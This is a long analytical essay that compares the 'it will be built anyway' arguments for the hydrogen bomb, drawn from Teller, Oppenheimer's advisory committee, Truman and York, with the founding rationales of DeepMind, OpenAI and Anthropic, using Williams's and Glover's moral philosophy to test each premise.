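# "It will be built anyway": the founding arguments of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind compared with Edward Teller's case for the hydrogen bomb

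## What does "someone will build it anyway" have to prove?

The inevitability argument is a common defence of work on dangerous technology. Its proponents reason that someone will build the technology anyway, so a responsible party should build it, preferably first. The physicist Edward Teller argued this way for the hydrogen bomb between 1945 and 1950. The founders of the AI companies DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic later gave similar reasons for building a technology they themselves thought dangerous.

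Edward Teller and Sam Altman made similar arguments seventy years apart. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history of the decision to build the hydrogen bomb, opens with a quotation from a letter that Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi on 31 October 1945, less than three months after Hiroshima. If such a weapon was possible, Teller wrote, "it is out of our powers to prevent it", and he and his colleagues could at most "retard its completion by some years". On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Elon Musk in an email reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it could not be stopped, he suggested, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

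Altman and Teller make nearly the same forecast but use it differently. Altman names a rival and cares about who gets there first. Teller mentions neither in his lines, and goes on to say that international control would have a more stable basis once people knew how large the problem was.

The hydrogen bomb, or "Super", gets its energy from fusing light atomic nuclei, whereas the fission bombs of 1945 split heavy ones. Its designers planned to use a fission bomb to start the fusion. They expected it to be about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and they knew of no upper limit, since more fuel would give a bigger explosion. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. This threshold is much vaguer than the test for a bomb, which is whether it explodes. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable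 AI models of its time.

### Four premises

Neither statement is a complete argument. A complete one needs four premises, in which "we" may stand for a country, a company or a single scientist:

- The forecast premise: someone will build the technology whether or not we take part.
- The first-builder premise: it matters greatly who builds it first.
- The better-hands premise: we would build it or use it more safely than the likely alternative.
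- The no-harm premise: our taking part does not itself make the outcome worse, for example by speeding up the race.

If all four hold, there is a good case that we should build the technology and try to be first. The case fails if any one of them does not hold, and the reason is different for each.

Without the forecast that someone else will build the technology, the builder is choosing between its own version and none, and none will usually look better if the builder believes the technology is dangerous. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a critique of long-range predictions about AI, argues that competitors who think AGI is coming feel immense pressure to reach it first. If AGI does become inevitable, that will be largely "because enough powerful competitors within the AI space" came to believe it was. The forecast could then be true and still depend on people acting on it. A founder who cites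 rivals' determination as evidence should ask how much of it is a reaction to founders with the same idea.

The first-builder premise fails if the result is the same whoever gets there first. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the starkest version of this claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) restates it as the claim that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) with current techniques, the result is a civilisational catastrophe. On that view, a careful laboratory gains nothing by beating a careless one. The paper also recognises that the prediction of catastrophe alone is not enough to argue that a nation should shut down its frontier AI development by treaty, which requires a broader argument. A much milder doubt about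 the premise is that, if the runner-up catches up quickly, a lead may give the first builder too little time to make a difference, even where it would matter in principle who builds it.

The strength of the better-hands premise depends on who the alternative is. Altman's email compares a new laboratory with Google. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reports a different comparison in later statements by Altman and by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Both say that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing AGI before authoritarian states do. The owner's character matters a great deal if the worry is misuse, as it is here, but much less if the worry is that nobody can control the system. The second problem calls for skill at alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. A developer might therefore be the better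 hands politically without being any better than its rivals at alignment.

That leaves the no-harm premise, which is easy to overlook because neither Teller's lines nor Altman's mention it. A new entrant attracts money, trains people and gives existing competitors a reason to hurry. *Against racing to AGI* granted in July 2025 that the rhetoric had moved towards a race and that some people believed one had begun, but did not accept that a race to AGI was actually under way. If that was right at the time, people who called on the United States to win were helping to start the race they described. The premise can be weakened to allow some harm, provided that the gain from having the technology in better hands is larger. But then somebody has to estimate both, and the builder is not a neutral judge of either.

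### Three strengths of forecast

"It will happen anyway" can mean several things, and people often defend a modest version and then draw a conclusion that requires a much stronger one.

The strongest version of the claim is that nobody can ever stop the technology. It covers every government and every agreement they might reach, for as long as the technology remains possible. If it is true, negotiation is pointless, and the sensible courses are to build or to prepare for the consequences. It is very hard to establish, and it is easily confused with a prediction about political will. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the US Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI, contains an example. Referring to experts who had called for a pause in AI development, Senator Richard Blumenthal told a hearing, "I don't think it's going to happen." The study argues that a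 belief in inevitability led him to conclude that legislation to slow AI would not come. His prediction may have been good, but the Senate would have had to pass that legislation, so he was partly reporting what legislators intended to do.

The more modest forecast that we alone cannot stop it is far easier to defend. A company that leaves the field does not make its competitors leave, and a few reluctant physicists could not have stopped the Soviet Union from building a hydrogen bomb. But the forecast supports seeking an agreement as much as it supports building.

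In the history of the hydrogen bomb, people with similar expectations drew both conclusions. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran the American government's wartime research office, worried in 1944 about a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union after the war. As Galison and Bernstein describe, they hoped the threat of a hydrogen bomb would persuade President Roosevelt to consider international control of atomic energy. They failed, and Roosevelt kept the secret and left his options open. In May 1945 Conant urged both an all-out research programme on the weapon, which he called the "super-duper", and "with equal priority" a push for an international armament commission. In 1949 Fermi tried to prevent the weapon's development, but reluctantly concluded that America would have to develop it if the Soviets did. His position was close to conditional restraint, an offer to hold back if rivals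 do the same.

Some recent writers on AI use the modest forecast to argue for international agreement. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) accepts that competition makes it "very difficult for any party to unilaterally stop", and concludes that governments must restrain the companies and then agree with one another to restrain themselves. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* quotes a draft treaty that takes a similar approach. Each party would refrain from developing superintelligence, prevent its development at home, and help, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to dissuade countries outside the treaty from developing it. These clauses would be unnecessary if one country's abstention were enough.

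So the choice between building and bargaining depends on whether rivals would accept terms and whether each side could check that the others were keeping them, which the forecast does not establish. A builder who relies on "we alone cannot stop it" needs a reason to think that an agreement is out of reach or that building will help to bring one about. Teller's remark about a more stable basis for control hints at the second reason. Each of several developers can truthfully say that the others would carry on without it, but all of them together cannot.

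The remaining version is that we can only delay it, which Teller's letter concedes. Whether this favours building depends on what people would do with the extra years. If they would go to negotiation or to research on controlling the technology, delay could be worth a good deal, and the forecast is a reason to hold back. If nothing would change in the meantime, delay is worth little. People who say "we can only delay it" seldom acknowledge that this also weakens the no-harm premise. If staying out would slow the technology down, joining speeds it up. They therefore have to argue that the lost time does not matter much, or that having the technology in safer hands more than makes up for it.

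### The weapons scientist's excuse

Moral philosophers have studied the same reasoning in the case of one person deciding whether to take a job. The best-known example comes from Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), a book he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no work. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that does research into chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such weapons and says he cannot accept. The older chemist replies that the job and the laboratory will still exist if George refuses, and that the job will go to a contemporary of his who has no such scruples and would probably push the research along with greater zeal.

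Utilitarians judge an act by how far its consequences promote general well-being, and Williams thinks they would find it obvious that George should accept the job. Williams stipulates that the forecast premise is true. George counts as the better hands because he would work less eagerly, and he does no harm by accepting because somebody will fill the post in any case. But two features of the story do not apply to Teller or to the founders of AI companies. George takes a post that a worse candidate would otherwise have filled, whereas someone who founds a new laboratory creates an additional one. George also does good by working slowly, which does not help a builder who plans to finish first.

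Williams replies to the utilitarian that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. Utilitarians have to reject this because they accept what Williams calls negative responsibility, the doctrine that I am just as responsible for what I allow or fail to prevent as for what I bring about. Williams objects that this ignores the other person's agency. The zealous chemist has his own intentions and projects, and George's refusal gives him an opportunity but doesn't make him take it. George's opposition to the weapons expresses a judgement that the work is wrong. If he treats it as just one more unpleasant feeling to count in the utilitarian calculation, he loses his integrity, which for Williams means losing his sense of his moral identity.

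Jonathan Glover's *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975) begins with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but correctly says that someone else will otherwise do it. Glover points out that if this excuse is sufficient, it also covers the hired killer and the gas-chamber attendant at Bergen-Belsen, since someone else would take those jobs too. He nonetheless finds the excuse hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their results. Asking "what if everyone did that?" does not help much, because once the description of the act includes the waiting replacement, the question tends to give the same answer as judging the act by its results. In response to Williams's appeal to integrity, Glover suspects that the person who refuses keeps clean hands but probably leaves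 others worse off.

Williams took up this charge in a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*. He argues that the charge is fair only when the person's real concern is with an image of himself as virtuous, and not when he refuses because of what the act is. This seems right as far as it goes, but Williams sets aside politics, where officials act on behalf of citizens who expect results from them. His defense of integrity therefore fits a physicist deciding whether to join a weapons project better than it fits the government that runs the project, and a company founder is somewhere in between.

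In the same essay, Williams grants the utilitarian a "reliable choice" only when it is certain beyond reasonable doubt that the worse outcome will follow if the agent holds back. He adds in a note that the more horrible the act, the more probable its justifying result must be. Altman's "almost definitely" might come close to that standard as a forecast that someone will build AI. It is much harder to see how anyone could be that sure of the better-hands premise, which depends on how two organisations will behave years later.

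Glover replies that the weapons scientist should count more of the consequences. A scientist who takes the job gives up the chance to do useful research, which the other applicants may not have wanted to do. Taking the job may also raise the standing of weapons work among colleagues, while refusing on principle may lower it a little and leaves the scientist free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Some of these effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls them spirals. His examples include a run on a currency, in which each person who stops buying gives others a reason to stop. A race to build a technology could work the same way, with each entrant making the next more likely, and it would be hard to say in advance where the spiral begins.

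Disputes about the arms trade often depend on the same comparison. Politicians sometimes defend sales to oppressive governments by arguing that the victims end up no worse off than they would have been without the sale. *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* (2020) answers that such sales often leave the victims worse off.

Glover accepts that side effects don't always count against taking the job. The excuse could succeed for an obscure scientist like George, who has a large family, no other prospects and perhaps no influence on anyone. Glover contrasts him with Bertrand Russell, whose refusal to go along with a general wrong might have mattered enormously. People who can raise large sums and recruit well-known researchers to a new laboratory are much closer to Russell's position than to George's.

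## What did Edward Teller argue about the hydrogen bomb, and was his forecast right?

Teller made his case for the hydrogen bomb in three texts between October 1945 and March 1950. Their arguments differ, and only the second involves a race.

The letter to Fermi of 31 October 1945 was a reply to advice that Fermi had helped to give. He sat on a panel that advised the Secretary of War, with fellow physicists Ernest Lawrence, Arthur Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. In late September the panel had recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb. Compton explained that they would "prefer defeat in war" to a victory won through the human disaster that its determined use would cause. He was willing to reconsider in ten years, when there might be an international government able to make the work safe or unnecessary.

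Galison and Bernstein report that Teller called moral opposition to the hydrogen bomb "a fallacy" and estimated that the United States could build one in five years. He argued that another country could plan its research so as to reach the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb at about the same time. He therefore forecast that Americans could delay the weapon but not prevent it.

The letter supports the forecast premise. It doesn't mention a rival, so its reason for doing the work is the hope that knowledge of the weapon would help international control, rather than the first-builder premise. Norris Bradbury, who succeeded Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, told his staff much the same thing that month. He said they had to know how terrible the weapon could be, just as people study cancer without wanting to catch it. But cancer exists whether or not anyone studies it. Bradbury admitted that "only by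 building something do you actually finally determine feasibility", so learning how terrible the weapon could be would require building one.

For four years the forecast had little practical effect. Teller, disappointed by the pace at Los Alamos, left for the University of Chicago. By his later count, three senior physicists worked on the project between 1947 and 1949, one for eight months, one for one month, and Teller himself for about two months. On 23 August 1949, he put the hydrogen bomb last on his list of subjects for a Los Alamos meeting on weapons.

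Six days later the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. An American aircraft picked up the debris in September, and on 13 October Teller circulated an open letter at Los Alamos. He wrote that it was essential either to develop the Super as early as possible or to be able to say "with reasonable confidence" that it was not feasible. He thought Soviet progress was at least comparable with American progress, and warned that if the Soviets demonstrated a Super first, "our situation will be hopeless".

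That is about the strongest form of the first-builder premise, and it no longer includes the hope for international control. In 1945 Teller's claim was about what any capable nation could do, but he was now making a claim about one country's speed, which needs different and much more specific evidence.

The last text, "Back to the Laboratories", appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March 1950, after the government had decided to go ahead. Teller called physicists back to weapons work and told them that the American people and their chosen representatives, not scientists, were responsible for deciding whether to build a hydrogen bomb and how to use it. By this argument, individual physicists need not check the four premises, because somebody with proper authority has already done so. The argument does not support any of the premises. The previous autumn, however, Teller himself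 had helped to persuade members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the country needed the weapon. The American people also had no say in the debate, because the government kept it secret.

Teller does not argue in any of these texts that the bomb would be in better hands with the United States than with the Soviet Union. He had emigrated from Germany in the 1930s and deeply distrusted the Soviet Union, and he probably thought the point too obvious to defend.

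### What Americans knew about Soviet work

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 was good evidence that Soviet physicists could carry out a large nuclear project, but no evidence that they were working on a hydrogen bomb. It should not have been much of a surprise. The physicist Herbert York writes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that most American atomic scientists had guessed in 1945 that the Soviet Union would need four or five years, and that its first test came four years and six weeks after the first American one. Los Alamos, however, had been planning on a first Soviet test in 1952.

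On 10 October, Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez told Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the Joint Committee, that the Soviet Union was giving the Super top priority and might be ahead. Their reasons were that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza was one of the world's leading authorities on light elements, and that a country that would struggle to match American production of ordinary atomic bombs had every incentive to get the bigger weapon first. These were reasons the Soviets might pursue the Super, but neither man knew of an actual Soviet project. Kapitza had left the Soviet atomic programme at the end of 1945, after falling out with Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw it.

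The inference spread quickly. Lawrence and Alvarez had met Teller at Los Alamos on 7 October, six days before his open letter. On 17 October McMahon wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, that there was "reason to fear" that the Soviets had given the Super top priority. An official who received warnings from McMahon, Teller and the Berkeley physicists could easily have mistaken them for independent reports.

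John Manley, the associate director of Los Alamos, was more candid. He wrote in a statement to the laboratory on the same day as Teller's letter that "our state of ignorance of their efforts is so nearly complete" that nobody should assume any timetable for them. He concluded that Los Alamos should work as fast as its resources allowed. This is a reasonable rule for someone who fears the worst, but it isn't a forecast, and it is awkward that under this rule, having less information always justifies more speed. Other people with the same lack of information reached the opposite conclusion.

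### The committee's reply

The General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of nine scientists and engineers chaired by Oppenheimer, met in Washington at the end of October to advise the Atomic Energy Commission. Glenn Seaborg was in Europe, and none of the eight members who attended endorsed a high-priority programme to build the hydrogen bomb. They nevertheless gave an "imaginative and concerted" effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

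They opposed only the Super. They wanted more fissionable material, more atomic weapons for use on the battlefield, and continued work on the "booster", a fission bomb that burns a little fusion fuel to increase its efficiency. The Super's size made it useful mainly against cities, and they could not say whether it would destroy more per dollar than fission bombs. It would also need tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that reactors have to make using neutrons that could otherwise produce plutonium.

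Six members, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, argued in an annex that the country should never build the weapon. They thought America could set an example by deciding against it, and so put some limit on the "totality of war". They considered it by no means certain that the Soviets would have one within a decade. In any case, they wrote, an American programme would not deter the Soviets from developing the weapon, and if the Soviets ever used one, America's large stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective a reprisal as a hydrogen bomb.

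The second half of that answer matters more. In it, the majority denied that the first builder would gain anything decisive, so it would stand even if Teller's forecast were right. Anyone who wanted to refute them had to explain what a Soviet Super could do that a large American stockpile of fission bombs would not deter.

Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi signed a separate annex. They called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed that the President invite other nations to pledge not to develop it. Without inspectors, such a pledge would usually depend on trust, but the whole committee had agreed that only a full test could show whether a design worked. A country that wanted a reliable Super would therefore have to explode one, and Fermi and Rabi thought it highly probable that instruments abroad would detect the explosion. If they detected one, America would still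 have its atomic bombs while it caught up.

Galison and Bernstein criticize both annexes. The majority would have given up the weapon whatever the Soviets did, while the minority's condition implied that a Soviet Super would make an American one necessary, and neither group explained this difference. The members also did not explain why most of them had accepted slow work on the Super since 1947 but now opposed any. Oppenheimer had told Conant on 21 October that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon".

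During the lunch break on 29 October, Oppenheimer gave Alvarez a much bolder argument. Alvarez recalled him saying that if the United States built the bomb, the Soviets would too, and that if it did not, they would not. This directly contradicted the forecast premise, and Oppenheimer had no better evidence for his claim than Lawrence and Alvarez had for theirs. He and his colleagues were wise to leave the argument out of their report, because the case they made there would hold even if the Soviets went ahead.

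### Strauss, Smyth and the better hands

The commission's own members split three to two. Their memorandum to President Truman, printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, set out technical premises that all five accepted, including that the Soviets knew the ideas and could probably develop the bomb in about the time America would need, and that America would be able to detect their first test. The five also agreed that if both countries went ahead, the arms race would intensify "in a new way". The chairman, David Lilienthal, recommended against development at that time, as did Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth, the only physicist among the five. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controls and, if that failed, to build the weapon and say so publicly.

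Strauss had started the push inside the commission with a memorandum of 5 October. He tried to settle the matter with Smyth by putting three questions to him in writing, and Smyth answered on the same page. Smyth agreed that a Super was within Soviet capabilities and that it was reasonable to assume the Soviets might undertake one. To the third question, whether America could then afford not to have such a weapon, he wrote "I don't know." He asked in turn whether, if the first two answers were yes, America could afford the international situation "for which we are in part responsible".

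Strauss filed the page under the label "oversimplification", which he thought Smyth was guilty of. Smyth accepted the forecast but saw that the conclusion did not follow, because American conduct was one of the causes of the danger. In his separate statement to Truman, he argued for starting with a refusal because it would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. He would not tie the refusal to any particular Soviet act, but he wanted an early review if new negotiations failed.

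Strauss (1949), in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, argued that a "government of atheists" was unlikely to hold back on moral grounds and would not believe an American promise of restraint. He estimated that the weapon might take two years to perfect, so a Soviet project begun some years earlier "may be well along to completion". He also warned that if America renounced the bomb and later changed its mind in a crisis, the Soviets might take the reversal as a sign of hostile intent. This is a good answer to Smyth, whose plan depended on being able to reverse the decision without serious harm.

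Strauss asked for much less than Teller did. He wanted the United States to be "as completely armed as any possible enemy". The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) likewise told the Secretary of Defense that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviets to have the weapon while America did not. A country could meet both demands by building the weapon second, provided it did so soon enough. Strauss and the Chiefs wanted speed because they did not know how far along the Soviets were, which brings the argument back to Manley's ignorance.

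McMahon attacked the moral case against the Super by asking Truman how scorching 1,000 square miles with one Super differed from destroying the same area with 143 fission bombs. This was a fair question for the committee, which had put the Super in a different moral category from the atomic bomb. But if the two are equivalent, a country with several hundred fission bombs is not in a hopeless position when its rival gets a Super, so McMahon could not easily also argue that losing the race would be fatal.

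The most searching reply to the better-hands premise came after the decision, in Hans Bethe's *The Hydrogen Bomb* (1950). Bethe had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war and had decided in October not to join the new project. He accepted that it would be better to lose one's life than one's liberty. But Americans objected mostly to the Soviet Union's methods, he wrote: the labour camps, the spying on friends, the broken treaties. He argued that a country that fought those methods by killing millions of civilians would give up what made it better. His argument is strongest against using the bomb and weaker against building one purely to deter, although he extended it to anyone who used the weapon as a threat.

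### Truman's decision

In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* of 31 January 1950, Truman (1950) announced that he had directed the commission to "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. He cited his duty to ensure that the country could defend itself against any possible aggressor. In a letter to Lilienthal the same day, Truman instructed the commission to determine whether the weapon was technically feasible, at a scale and pace to be agreed with the Department of Defense. He did not first propose the Fermi–Rabi pledge to the Soviet government or make the secret approach to it that Dean and Strauss had favoured.

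The second directive, to build at full speed, came six weeks later. In the meantime, the public learned that the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who attended a conference on the Super at Los Alamos in April 1946, had spied for the Soviet Union. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, say that his case definitely influenced the directive. His case seemed to make the forecast nearly certain, since the Soviets now had the American design.

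Teller's design did not work. He had proposed heating one end of a cylinder of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, with a fission bomb and letting the reaction spread along it. Within months of Truman's decision, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his assistant Cornelius Everett found that igniting it would take far more tritium than Teller had assumed. Ulam and Fermi then found that even if the fuel ignited, the reaction would probably lose heat too fast to spread. Bethe wrote in a secret history in 1952 that "every important point of the 1946 thermonuclear program had been wrong", and that the same information would have led the Soviets to the same failure. Early in 1951, Ulam and Teller solved the problem by proposing to use the energy of a fission bomb to compress separate fusion fuel before igniting it. Teller was right that a hydrogen bomb was possible, but in 1949 he was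 urging a crash programme on a design that could not have produced one. Bethe thought the calculations could have been done before Truman's decision, because the data already existed.

### What the Soviets were doing

York wrote in 1975, when Soviet records were still closed. David Holloway, the historian who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, recalls that he could interview leading Soviet weapons scientists only after the Soviet Union opened up in the late 1980s. Of the later accounts, German Goncharov's *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union* (1997) is especially useful because Goncharov joined the Soviet project in 1952, helped to develop its first true hydrogen bomb and later worked from the original documents.

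The USSR began work on the weapon before Truman's announcement. Soviet intelligence officers had an early version of the American design by 1945, and in 1948 the physicist Igor Tamm recruited a group, including the young Andrei Sakharov, to study whether a hydrogen bomb was possible. Sakharov soon proposed a different design, with alternating layers of fusion fuel and uranium around an atomic bomb. Early in 1949 Beria personally offered to move him to the secret weapons bureau, according to the website sakharov.space. He began working there permanently in March 1950.

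So the forecast was right in its modest form, because Soviet physicists did not need an American crash programme to give them the idea or the assignment. In October 1949 Lawrence and Alvarez feared that the Soviets were ahead, but Goncharov gives the United States a four-year head start in studying the weapon's feasibility. York dates both countries' high-priority programmes to the same few months of late 1949 and early 1950.

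The Soviets then caught up quickly. On 1 November 1952 the United States tested Mike, the first device of the Teller–Ulam type, which yielded ten megatons (ten million tons of TNT) but was far too cumbersome to use as a weapon. On 12 August 1953 the Soviet Union tested Sakharov's layered device. It yielded 400 kilotons, a small fraction of Mike's power, but *The Soviet Response* points out that it was small enough to drop from an aircraft. In March 1954 the United States tested a 15-megaton design suitable for aircraft. The Soviets followed in November 1955 with a device of a few megatons that used a compression scheme like Teller and Ulam's.

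How far the Soviets lagged behind the Americans depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. Sakharov's supporters can put the gap at barely ten months, from the American Mike test to the Soviet test of August 1953. York argues that the 1953 device was not a superbomb, because its design could not be scaled up indefinitely and its yield was no greater than that of King, a 500-kiloton pure fission bomb the Americans had tested in November 1952. By his count, the gap was three years from Mike to the first Soviet superbomb, or twenty months between comparable weapons.

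Sakharov, who by the time he wrote his memoirs had every reason to dislike both Stalin and the arms race, thought Stalin would not have stopped if America had. He wrote that Stalin and Beria already understood what the weapon could do, and that they would have taken an American halt for either a trick or a sign of weakness. He dismissed the Fermi–Rabi proposal for the same reason. This is an informed judgement, since he wasn't present when Stalin made decisions. But it fits the dates, and it makes what Oppenheimer told Alvarez look very unlikely.

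### Did America have to be first?

If Stalin would have gone ahead anyway, the remaining question is what the United States would have lost by waiting. York, who tried to answer it, was not a natural critic of the programme, having been the first director of Livermore, the second weapons laboratory, which Teller had lobbied for. He imagined that the United States took the committee's advice, giving up the Super but continuing to improve its fission bombs and boosters, while the Soviets ignored its example and at first did exactly what they did in reality. The Soviet test of August 1953 would then have set off a large American programme. York expected the Americans to take about as long to build the Super as they had after 1950, or somewhat less, because they would have had more theory, results from the booster tests and much better computers.

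| | First American multimegaton test | First Soviet multimegaton test |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| American restraint, York's worst plausible case | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |
| American restraint, York's most probable case | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |

In York's worst plausible case, the two countries would have developed the hydrogen bomb within months of each other. He did not think those months would have mattered, since going from a successful prototype to a significant number of weapons usually takes years and America had the larger production capacity. In the meantime, America would have had a large stock of fission bombs, and bombs like King to match the Soviet device of 1953. In his most probable case, the Soviets would have taken longer, because there would have been no Mike test to reveal that a much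 more powerful design existed.

That last assumption is the weakest part of the argument. *Thermonuclear milestones* (1996), a *Physics Today* article on the early Soviet programme, says that espionage gave some help but that many important ideas were developed independently. If Soviet physicists could have found the compression scheme without Mike, York's worst case was the more likely one.

Mike's fallout might also have helped the Soviets. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that the debris could have revealed that the fuel had been very strongly compressed, and that he would have expected the Soviets to need about three years to use the information. British scientists did learn this from the debris of the 1955 Soviet test. Sakharov, however, recalled in his memoirs that he and a colleague gathered fresh snow to look for traces of Mike, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample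 down the drain. It therefore remains unclear whether the American test sped up the Soviet one, so the no-harm premise is also unsettled.

York's American dates are also open to doubt. Bethe said that the Teller–Ulam idea "came about by a series of accidents". One was the choice of a particular device for a 1951 test, which was part of the response to the Soviet atomic bomb. If the United States had renounced the Super, it might not have run that test and might have taken longer to have the idea. York's reply about theory and computers is plausible, but nobody can say to within a few months when an idea that depended on accidents would have come.

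York also counts only weapons. Dean had warned Truman that a Soviet monopoly, even a potential one, might shake the confidence of America's friends in Western Europe. A Soviet Super in 1955 with no American equivalent might have done real political damage whatever the stockpiles, though it is hard to say how much. But that is a much smaller worry than Teller's, and the events of 1953 count somewhat against his. For several months the Soviet Union had a tested fusion weapon that an aircraft could drop, while the largest American device could not be carried by air, and the American position was not hopeless.

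Teller had conceded in 1945 that there could be a delay, and in York's most probable case it would have lasted two or three years. That time might have been useful, because Stalin died in March 1953 and York thought that Eisenhower and Khrushchev were both more seriously interested in limiting arms than their predecessors. He thought the chance of an agreement to forgo the superbomb was much less than even, but that such an agreement would have been valuable enough to justify some small risk.

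The international control that Teller had hoped for came slowly. The first treaty to limit hydrogen bombs was agreed in 1963, more than ten years after the Mike test, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. Each side could check the others from a distance by detecting their explosions, much as Fermi and Rabi had proposed, but by then all three had hydrogen bombs.

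## Why did DeepMind's founders set out to build a technology they feared?

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, which most AI researchers then thought too remote to discuss seriously. Hassabis was a neuroscientist who had developed video games, Legg had written a doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines, and Suleyman had worked on social policy and conflict resolution. Legg said publicly that he thought the technology might end in human extinction. Hassabis talked mostly about what AGI could do for science. The founders' main reason for going ahead was not that someone would build it anyway, and Legg came closest to making that argument in those years.

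Legg left dated statements about his motives from before and just after the founding, but most of what Hassabis and Suleyman have said about theirs dates from years later, when DeepMind was famous and many people had begun to worry about AI. The fullest account is Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026). According to the Council on Foreign Relations (*Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*), Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, so his account of 2010 also depends heavily on what Hassabis remembers.

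### Legg's warnings

In the last chapter of his 2008 thesis, Legg considered several ways of building an intelligent machine, such as simulating the brain or evolving programs, and argued only that nobody could be sure they would all fail. He thought even a small chance of success justified preparing early, because a machine cleverer than people could design still better machines. If people waited until such machines seemed close, he wrote, it would be too late to think the matter through. Teller had told Fermi that nobody could prevent the hydrogen bomb. Legg's claim was much weaker, and he used it to argue for preparing for such machines, not for building them.

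Legg was more definite a year later. On 31 October 2009, by then a researcher at University College London, he gave a public talk at Birkbeck College. The last topic on the programme was whether building a superintelligent machine is a good idea (Upcoming, 2009). *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009), written two days later, describes the final slide. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would run at a petaflop (a thousand trillion operations a second), and that researchers would have powerful algorithms explaining a type of layered neural network and would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then be working on brain-like AGI, and some would get promising results that gave them access to supercomputers a thousand times faster than a desktop. But there would still be no practical theory of "Friendly AI", the term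 at the time for AI that is reliably safe for humanity.

This is close to the forecast premise. Wood thought it would be very hard to move researchers from AGI to safety, because they work independently in many parts of the world. But the scenario is not a reason to start another AGI group, as Legg helped to do a year later. If the danger comes from many groups making progress before anyone understands safety, one more group adds to it.

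According to TIME, Hassabis and Legg met at University College London in 2009. They reportedly bonded over a lecture Legg gave that year. It is unclear whether this was the Halloween talk, and Wood does not mention Hassabis.

Legg had already sketched a reason for building in a 2009 blog post about how to fund safe AGI. He was responding to the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a small non-profit that studied the dangers of AI, which he understood to believe that AGI was so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, aiming at a provably correct system, could produce anything safe. He called this "betting on one horse" and expected it to fail. He proposed a parent organisation, "a kind of AGI VC company", that would back several promising teams and drop those that made no progress. It would develop general ideas about safety in the background,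 and once a team began to make serious progress, it would work on making that team's design as safe as possible.

So Legg expected most of the safety work to come late, when there was a real design to work on. He defended this order in a 2011 interview, a year after the founding, calling it "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". Researchers did not yet agree on what intelligence was, he said, and could hardly make something safe without knowing how it would work. Norris Bradbury had said much the same of the hydrogen bomb in 1945. The point is reasonable as engineering, but the plan works only if the leading team has time to stop and do the safety work before anyone overtakes it. The blog post does not explain what to do about a rival outside the parent organisation.

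In a 2011 interview later cited by TIME, Legg estimated a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Asked for the chance that humanity would die out within a year of something like human-level AI, he said "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He also worried that by the time mainstream researchers took the danger seriously, companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race. He was talking about publicity for the risks, but a company that showed AGI was within reach could cause the same panic. DeepMind's progress later alarmed Elon Musk, which helped lead to the founding of a rival, OpenAI.

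### Solving intelligence first

Hassabis recalls telling investors in 2010, "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else" (McDowell, 2026). He says that the investors were quite confused, and that he and his colleagues really meant it. In *The Infinity Machine by Sebastian Mallaby (2026)*, Barrington summarises Mallaby's account of the thinking behind the pitch, which was that society's hardest problems, from stabilising the financial system after 2008 to feeding a growing population, were growing faster than people's ability to solve them, and that more intelligence would close the gap.

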